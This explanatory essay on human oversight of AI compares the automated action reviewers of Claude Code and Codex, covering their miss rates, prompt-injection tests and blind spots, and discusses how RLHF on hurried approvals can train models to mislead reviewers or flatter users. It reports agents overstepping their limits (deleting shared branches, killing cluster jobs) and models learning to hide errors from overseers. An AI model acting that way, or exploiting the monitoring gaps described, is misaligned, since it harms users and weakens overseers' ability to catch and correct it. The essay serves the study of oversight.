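The second stage gives the public a say on questions that evidence can't answer, such as whether police should use facial recognition even if it works. But councillors may approve a popular system that treats a minority badly, or may not understand the report. The procedure is also slow and designed for governments. A software company can't hold a public consultation before each update to its coding agent, but it could adopt the rule that a reviewer doesn't count as a safeguard until a trial has shown what the reviewer catches.

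### Why keep human review anyway?

People can have reasons to want a human decision even when a machine is more accurate, so the best case for keeping rules on human review doesn't depend on reviewers catching many errors in routine work.

**Contestability** means that people can challenge decisions made about them. Green notes that automated decisions often leave people without notice or a real chance to object. Reviewing an objection is easier than checking every case. To do more good than harm, DocBot's reviewer had to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong plan as a right one. If half of appealed decisions are wrong, a reviewer only has to be more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one. The person appealing can also supply facts the system never had, such as a payslip that explains a supposed debt.

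The 50% figure is invented. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy may arrive after the harm. These objections are good reasons to tell people about their rights, speed up appeals and suspend decisions until appeals are resolved. They also mean that appeals can't replace checks on the system as a whole.

Dignity is a reason to have a person consider someone's circumstances when the decision involves a moral judgement or an unusual case. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Someone who loses a benefit after missing an appointment may reasonably want to explain why to a person who can understand. But the argument supports only a review in which somebody listens and can change the result. An official who has five seconds for each case and clicks a button out of the claimant's sight does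 not provide such a review. This may be worse than openly automating the decision, because the claimant thinks that a person has considered the case.

A rule on human review can also ensure that there is **a named decision-maker**. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. The risk is that the person named will be a junior reviewer with no control over the system. Reviewers should answer for what they could have noticed and changed in the time they had. The official who chose the system should answer for whether it was fit to use. Green's written justification would record that official's name before anything went wrong.

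## Handing review to automated systems

A right of appeal, dignity and a named decision-maker are reasons for human review of decisions about people, but they have little to do with whether a coding agent should install a package. For actions like that, a third answer to the dispute over oversight is that if people are bad at staying attentive, a machine should review the actions and call a person only rarely. Anthropic and OpenAI both released automated reviewers for their coding agents in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has since made its reviewer the default.

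### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode first applies fixed rules. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since reading changes nothing and the programmer can check the edits later. Critical locations such as the home directory remain separately protected. Auto mode also suspends any pre-approval rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Many users had written such rules.

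Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent about any such instructions it finds. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up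 old branches" (separate lines of development in a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic published in March 2026, twenty false alarms would take around 5,000 harmless actions, and three unrelated false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries. A run of three therefore nearly always has a common cause. The agent may be trying to do something dangerous, but according to Anthropic the usual cause is that the reviewer lacks facts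 about the user's systems.

When an agent runs unattended, there may be no human to consult. Anthropic's March design ended the process after repeated blocks. In the current version, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

### Misses against false alarms

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff's sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

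| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions it blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions it missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks it missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check sees only the actions that the filter flags, and it can only uphold or cancel those flags. It therefore reduces false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions missed, because each correct flag it cancels lets a dangerous action go ahead. The full pipeline's catch rate is the filter's catch rate multiplied by the share of correct flags that the slower check upholds, so that share is 0.83 ÷ 0.934, or about 89%. By the same calculation, it upholds only 0.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 5%, of false alarms, so it is good at telling the two kinds of flag apart.

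For the invented company's 100 dangerous requests and 49,900 harmless ones, the filter alone would stop 93 dangerous requests and block about 4,240 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 dangerous requests and block about 200 harmless ones. Using both stages would therefore let through ten more dangerous requests a year but avoid about 4,000 needless blocks.

That looks like a bad trade-off if a dangerous action costs $10,000 and a needless block only makes the agent retry. The better argument for the second stage is how users would react without it. With the filter alone, false alarms would reach twenty after about 235 harmless actions, and the prompts would come back. Programmers who had chosen auto mode to avoid prompts might then turn off the checks altogether.

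The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The sample came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might miss more of that kind.

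In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission to take an action the user hadn't named. The user knows better than any model what they meant to permit. An approval prompt such as "Did you mean the shared copies too?" would use that knowledge in a way that "Allow this command?" doesn't.

The reviewer has changed since March. In August it blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the reviewer for two weeks, then gave it more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so it's less likely that the reviewer was simply fitted to the test. The attacks were artificial and unusually hostile, so 7% isn't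 an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

### Less harm in real sessions?

Tests on chosen actions can't show whether users suffer less damage. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

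Another problem, besides users choosing their own mode, is that the model that graded the harm may use the same criteria for harm as the reviewer. It would then tend to miss the same harms, making auto mode look safer than it is.

The comparison also leaves out how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would then have the lower rate among flagged sessions but the higher rate overall. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the numbers could just as easily go the other way, but Anthropic could rule it out only by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

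The result is still some evidence that handing over review did not make these sessions much more dangerous. If it had, a difference of this size in the opposite direction would be surprising.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Codex already had a sandbox, and OpenAI added a separate Codex agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex can leave it. Codex may need to leave the sandbox to reach the network, for instance, because network access is off by default according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions.

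*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and manual approval of the other 720 would have meant an interruption for each. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

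| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading and editing within the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and agent's tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What brings back the user | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
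| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Missed overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and the results of tool calls from its reviewer, because it found that the reviewer did worse on overreaching actions when it had them. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up "job abc123" or made up the name before proposing to cancel it. OpenAI's reviewer receives both the messages and the results, and can run its own read-only checks. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same actions, and the miss rates in the table come from cases too different for ranking the products.

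OpenAI's false alarm rate also has a weakness. Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer against requests that users had approved, but the reviewer exists because human approval is unreliable. If some users approved bad requests by reflex, a reviewer that let those requests through would still have scored as correct.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both its own auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 scenarios, run ten times each, in which the agent read material containing hostile instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with the permission checks off. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test shows very little about Anthropic's reviewer. With full access, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03%.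 The rate was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of the difference. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI doesn't present the reviewer as a guarantee. Its testers found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. That danger needs other kinds of monitoring. For its own staff, OpenAI also limits Codex to the sandboxed modes and requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses.

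### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview on Claude's Team plan, aimed mainly at people who would otherwise skip permission checks. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported on 14 August that auto mode became the default that day for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it.

Almost any reviewer is an improvement for someone who skips every check. But as the default, auto mode also takes over from people who did read their prompts, and their only sign of the change might be a notice at the top of one session. Anthropic justified the switch by comparing auto mode with an average user, which is the right comparison for a default but is little guide to how it affects the careful minority. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about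 25% more pull requests, though busier programmers may be more likely to adopt it.

Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and provider. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

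On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company said its tests had helped it strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. The gap matters because a programmer can usually inspect a change before releasing it, whereas someone who asks an assistant to handle email or shopping often can't undo an action. Some approval prompts remain for that reason. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the browser assistant still asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal data.

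Release notes from the weeks after the announcement show Anthropic removing one human decision and setting a condition on another. On 3 November, it added a prompt that appeared before certain tools sent the user's email address over the network. By 9 November, it had narrowed the check and replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop and wait. On 30 October, it had already changed the list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve one they are unable to read in full. That last change applies the design view inside an automated system, since it ensures that people can at least see what they are deciding about.

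Auto mode also reduces contact with the user by nudging the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Those questions draw on what the user knows best, so a team that relies on them should explicitly instruct the agent to ask them.

### Critics and debate

Models can also help a person judge without taking over the decision. An AI critic points out faults in another system's work. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If so, the judge can settle questions they couldn't have worked out alone.

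Suppose one model argues that the clean-up command removes only unused folders, and its opponent replies that the last item, `~/`, is the user's home directory. The programmer judging the dispute can settle it by looking up what the symbol means, without understanding the rest of the project. The method works only when the dispute comes down to a point small enough for the judge to check. If it depends on how two parts of a large program interact, the judge may choose the model that argues more fluently.

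Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give limited support for using AI critics to help human reviewers. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, quotations from sources helped fact-checkers, but opposing arguments made no difference. The two sides couldn't answer each other, so this wasn't a full test of debate. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw candidate answers with short reasons corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. On this evidence, a critic should point to something the person can verify rather than add another opinion. It also must not raise objections when nothing is wrong, because people will learn to ignore a critic that objects to every command.

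Mitchell and colleagues suggest a "guardian agent" that would watch the overseer as well as the system and raise an alert when, for example, the overseer seemed to have stopped reading. This is only a proposal so far, and it would put the overseer under surveillance.

### Will better models make overseers unnecessary?

Some people expect the problem of human oversight to disappear as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In their view, oversight exists because systems do things their users don't want, so better alignment will leave overseers less and less to catch.

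The argument for automated review is already persuasive for routine commands. With the costs assumed earlier, sending an action to a person who catches half of the harmful ones was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above about 0.06%. In the invented company, that chance is 0.2% before any review and about 0.03% after an automated reviewer has stopped 83 of the 100 dangerous requests. Showing the remaining requests to a person would cost more than it saved, even with today's agents.

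Mitchell and colleagues reply that the claim, taken as a forecast about all oversight, relies on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. So far, incidents inside AI companies support their view. Anthropic describes one in which an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. The automated reviewer caught it, which is good evidence that the reviewer is useful and that agents still need one.

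This reply may not last. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They discuss this under a heading about the "far future", which a footnote says may arrive as soon as late 2026. Mitchell and colleagues make the more durable point that people want different and sometimes conflicting things, so no agent can be perfect for everyone. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Even an agent that serves its user perfectly can harm somebody else. Firms supervise employees with wide permissions for the same reason, and ask for a second signature on large payments.

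Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce the promised alignment, because tired overseers approve things they shouldn't.

Automated review also creates work for people, who have to set its rules. By default, auto mode trusts little beyond the project and its existing code repositories, so an administrator has to list the organisation's other servers and services. If the list is too short, the reviewer blocks ordinary work, and if it's too long, private data can go to places it shouldn't. No model can decide what belongs on the list from the code alone, because that depends on contracts and on what the organisation is prepared to risk.

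Someone also has to judge the blocked requests. If the invented company sent every block to its programmers, they would see about 283 requests a year, and 83 of them (29%) would be dangerous. The share of dangerous requests was similar in the experiments where people caught half or more of them. But these programmers could only undo blocks. If they recognised half of the dangerous requests and approved the rest, about 41 dangerous actions that the machine had stopped would go ahead. Their review would be a third stage, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the second.

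Approving a blocked action should take more than a click. In auto mode, a user who wants to lift a block by message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a command would overwrite. In Codex, the user's approval covers only one retry of the exact action, and OpenAI's reviewer can still refuse it.

Auditing the reviewer is the hardest of these jobs because people complain about needless blocks but not about dangerous requests that the reviewer allows. In the invented company, the nearly 50,000 requests that the reviewer allowed would include 17 dangerous ones, or about one in 2,900. An auditor who spent ten seconds on each request and recognised every dangerous one would find one for every eight hours of reading. An organisation would learn more by testing the reviewer on actions already known to be dangerous.

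A person should still review a few actions before they happen. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Such changes are rare enough for someone to read carefully, mistakes can be hard to reverse, and the right timing may depend on something the agent can't know, such as a product launch that afternoon. Auto mode blocks production deployments by default unless the user has authorised them, and a team can add a rule that restores the approval prompt for a particular command. The programmer who answers that prompt may not have seen another all week, and so may be less tired of prompts but also out of practice at reviewing them.

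## Using approvals to train AI systems

A careless approval normally harms only the people affected by that one decision. But if a developer uses approvals to train the next version of a system, a careless one can also affect people who never saw the case. For example, a programmer who approves a confident but mistaken summary late on a Friday makes the next version slightly more likely to write similar summaries.

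Training from human feedback usually starts with people rating a model's answers or choosing the better of two. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those judgements. The developer then uses this second model to score new answers from the main model, and trains the main model to give high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback is still central to training, although developers now often add synthetic data, such as examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave.

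### From a tired click to a trained habit

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could make oversight worse over time. An alert overseer may question an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may accept any plan that reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next overseer less reason to stop and think, so even more approvals come from people who aren't paying attention. The developer can cause this unintentionally by measuring whether overseers approve but not how carefully they do so.

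The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Researchers have tested some of its links separately. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which fits the first link but doesn't prove that tiredness was the cause. Experiments also show that training on human judgements can make errors harder to catch. The evidence that the outputs of models trained this way then weaken people's judgement comes from users seeking personal advice, not from overseers at work.

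There is also no clear evidence for the middle step of the loop, in which companies train AI systems on users' approvals. Companies train chatbots on users' ratings, but a click on an approval prompt is a different signal. Mitchell and colleagues show that developers use similar signals to evaluate agents, but not that they train agents on them.

Researchers could test the loop by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from the same people after three hours of work. Fresh reviewers would then check the work of both copies without knowing which was which. If the hypothesis is right, they should let through more of the second copy's errors.

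### Why quality and polish rise together

Suppose the reward that a developer measures, *R*, has two parts:

*R* = *Q* + *S*.

*Q* is the true quality of an output, and *S* is whatever raises approval without raising quality, such as fluent wording, flattery or a layout that hides the difficult part. Training uses only the total. In the standard set-up that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses, a number *β* sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The result is that

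new share of an output ∝ old share × e^(*βR*) = old share × e^(*βQ*) × e^(*βS*).

Training therefore makes an output more common if it is better, and also if it is merely easier to approve. A small amount of training raises average quality in proportion to Var(*Q*) + Cov(*Q*, *S*), and average *S* in proportion to Var(*S*) + Cov(*Q*, *S*), where Var measures how much a quantity varies between outputs and Cov measures how far the two rise and fall together. If *Q* and *S* are unrelated, both averages rise, and the one that varies more rises faster. When nearly all of a model's outputs are equally good, further training mostly selects for polish.

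An invented example shows what this does to an overseer. Half of a system's outputs are correct, 30% are plainly wrong, and 20% are fluently wrong, meaning that the mistake is hidden in convincing text. The overseer approves 90% of the correct outputs, 40% of the plainly wrong ones and 70% of the fluently wrong ones. In each round of training, the developer multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. (Two rounds are the same as using the formula above with *β* = 2 and the logarithm of the approval rate as the reward.)

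| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 63.4% | 73.5% |
| Plainly wrong | 30% | 16.9% | 8.7% |
| Fluently wrong | 20% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Overall approval rate | 71% | 77.6% | 82.1% |
| Overseer's catch rate | 48% | 43.8% | 39.9% |

The system has improved, and about 74% of its outputs are now correct. But the overseer now catches only about 40% of errors, down from 48%, despite being as attentive as before. Training removed most of the plain errors but few of the fluent ones, so fluent errors now make up two-thirds of those remaining, up from 40%.

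Output quality and the difficulty of oversight can therefore rise together. The number of wrong outputs that get through still falls, from 26 in every 100 to about 16, so the developer has good reason to release the new version. But the overseer contributes less. Of every 100 outputs, they used to stop 24 wrong ones and 5 correct ones, and now stop about 11 wrong ones and 7 correct ones. The developer can't see this decline in the approval rate, which rises from 71% to 82%.

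Now suppose the approvals used for training came from a tired overseer, who approves 95% of correct outputs, 60% of plain errors and 95% of fluent errors. After two rounds, only 61% of outputs are correct, and fluent errors have grown from 20% to 24% of outputs. If a rested overseer with the original approval rates takes over, they approve 23 wrong outputs in every 100, instead of 16, because the system was trained on the tired overseer's approvals.

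### Training that misled reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

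The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each. The passages were several thousand words long, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument for its answer. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers tried two rewards for answers, one from a general model of which chatbot replies people prefer and one from a model of how people judge answers to this kind of question. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

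| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, general preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Answers, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the fall in catch rates. Laziness can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

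Part of the explanation is that training removed the mistakes people knew how to find. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's faulty programs also had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so students resorted to their own tests, which the programs often passed.

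When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The choice of reward, rather than training itself, had therefore made errors more persuasive. The programming reward was crude and matched the reviewers' shortcuts unusually closely. Both models were also far smaller than those of 2026, and neither was an agent that carried out actions.

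In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it excessively flattering, and later withdrew it. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case shows that a major developer used quick approvals as a reward and found that they could make a model's behavior worse. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed by themselves, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave its explanation only as an early assessment.

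### Do people reward what weakens their judgement?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to see how such answers affect people.

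In one of these, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on them, which suggests that a warning label may not protect a reviewer.

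However, the other chatbot in the comparison was harsh. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told it to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who prefer flattery to a scolding may still prefer a balanced answer to either. The experiments also didn't train any model on the ratings. Cheng and colleagues think that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they infer this from people's preferences.

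Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They searched for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them, and in others it scripted a user's messages to a partner word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

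A separate set of more than 500,000 conversations included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was well below average when users had already acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs, and these users often expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because people who have been misled, like overseers who approve a convincing error, usually don't know it.

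These ratings can't show that people liked the harmful part of a conversation, because users rated whole conversations, only some users left ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each and picked the ones scored highest by a model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not much change the share that were disempowering. This result counts against the strongest version of the loop, in which whatever users like automatically becomes more common. However, a reward that neither favors nor penalizes disempowering answers does not remove them.

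### What could break the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on human preferences can be part of oversight only if developers audit approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight is. In the invented example, an auditor with more time would recheck some of the approved outputs, and the developer would withdraw the reward for any that were wrong.

Auditing a small sample of approvals does little if the developer corrects only the errors found there. Even if the auditor caught every error in a random tenth of approvals, fluent errors would still earn a reward 63% of the time, down from 70%. The developer could penalize each error found ten times as heavily, to account for those in the unchecked nine-tenths, although training would then depend heavily on a few cases. It could also use the sample to learn which features, such as a confident tone, lead reviewers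 to approve mistakes, and adjust the reward accordingly.

An audit also needs someone or something that can recognise the right answer. Wen and colleagues had answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests for each program. Nothing comparable exists for a plan whose harm may appear a year later. Asking users for ratings later would help when they come to regret an action, but not when they never discover the mistake. The developer must also be willing to act on what its checkers say. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite concerns from its expert testers.

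Another remedy is to give hurried approvals less weight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or whether review time fails to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. A developer could leave hurried approvals out of its training data. This would easily remove some reflexive clicks, but it would also discard quick approvals of simple actions. If slow approvals counted for more, training could also favour long, tangled outputs that take time to read, so the developer would have to compare review times for outputs of similar length. Slow reviewers can still be wrong, as the students who judged the programs were. Timing reviews also means monitoring people at work, and a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the prompt open for a while before clicking.

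Developers can also replace human ratings with AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs, often against written principles. A model doesn't tire, and it can check far more outputs than people can. AI feedback therefore removes the first link in the loop, from tiredness to careless approval, but it doesn't remove *S*. If developers trained the judging model on human preferences, it may overrate fluent text, as people do. If it resembles the model it judges, it may share that model's errors and miss problems that a person would notice.

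Mitchell and colleagues warn that the move to AI feedback also makes it harder for people to correct a system. Their own argument weakens this objection, because approvals from tired reviewers corrected little in the first place. But people with the time and knowledge to disagree with the judging model still need to check it, and a developer that turned to AI feedback to save money may not want to pay them.

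## Testing whether oversight works

Developers need to know how well their overseers perform if they want to give careless approvals less weight, and so do employers who want to know whether rest breaks help. The fairest way to find out is to compare how the AI system alone, a person alone, and the two together perform on the same cases. In the DocBot example, DocBot alone got 90 of 100 plans right, a doctor alone got 80, and the two together got 87. A hospital that compared the pair only with its doctors would conclude that the arrangement worked, while one that compared the pair only with DocBot might dismiss the reviewer.

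Both views of oversight have to pass this test. Someone who adds a reviewer to a finished system claims that the reviewer and system together do less harm than the system alone. Someone who redesigns the system and the job around the reviewer also claims that the redesign works better than a plain approval step, and needs results from both to show that it was worth its cost.

The comparison should measure harm as well as accuracy. Suppose each wrong plan that DocBot gets through does 10 units of harm, and each good plan that the doctor wrongly overturns does 1. Without a reviewer, DocBot's ten wrong plans would do 100 units of harm. With the doctor reviewing, four wrong plans remain and do 40 units, and the nine overturned good plans add 9, for a total of 49. The doctor lowers accuracy from 90% to 87% but cuts the harm by about half.

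A hospital can measure how well the system performs alone, without letting it treat anyone, by running it on past cases with known outcomes. A software company can run its agent on a copy of its systems, where a bad command does no damage.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The size and direction of the difference between the pair and its better member depended on the task and on whether the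 human or the AI was better at it.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

One team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate the last two rows. People alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. People alone were right 81% of the time at classifying pictures of birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who knew things the risk tool didn't.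 If it's right, a reviewer is less likely to improve a system that is already better than the reviewer at the task.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what an overseer does. However, the AI is out of date, since most of it was not generative and the experiments came before today's coding agents.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This last result fits the idea of sending people only the decisions they are well placed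 to make, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as exploratory.

The update also found that explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect. But the catch rate could fall despite that gain, as it did when DocBot explained its plans.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include, disagreeing only on papers it couldn't read in full. The update leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

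Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The others can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without people. An organisation that wants to justify using human reviewers needs to know how well the AI performs alone on the work they review, and it can't learn that from averages over many kinds of work.

### Planting known errors

A full comparison takes time, and its result can go out of date when the model or the staff change. Seeded errors are a cheaper way to keep checking one part of it, the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and recommend planting them in an agent's output. The invented company, whose programmers review a shortlist of 1,000 requests a year, could do it like this:

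1. **Choose realistic errors.** A security engineer collects commands from past incidents and near misses, and includes subtle ones, such as a clean-up command that ends in `~/`.
2. **Plant them unannounced.** Programmers know that the company runs such tests, but not when. The planted requests look like real ones and arrive at random times.
3. **Count the catches.** The company records which planted requests each programmer refused. It also checks a sample of refused real requests, because someone who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
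4. **Correct the errors before they do harm.** Approving a planted request runs nothing. The programmer learns soon afterwards that it was a test, and the company removes the approval from its records and from any data it uses for training.

The last step takes more care when the decision is about a person. If a company lowers a real job applicant's score to test whether the hiring manager notices, it has to restore the score before anyone sends a rejection. It would be safer to run the test with an invented applicant.

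Seeding works only where somebody knows the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once, so testers may not agree on what counts as an unfair score. The hiring company could still plant two nearly identical applications with different names and see whether the manager notices that the system scored them differently.

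### What airports do

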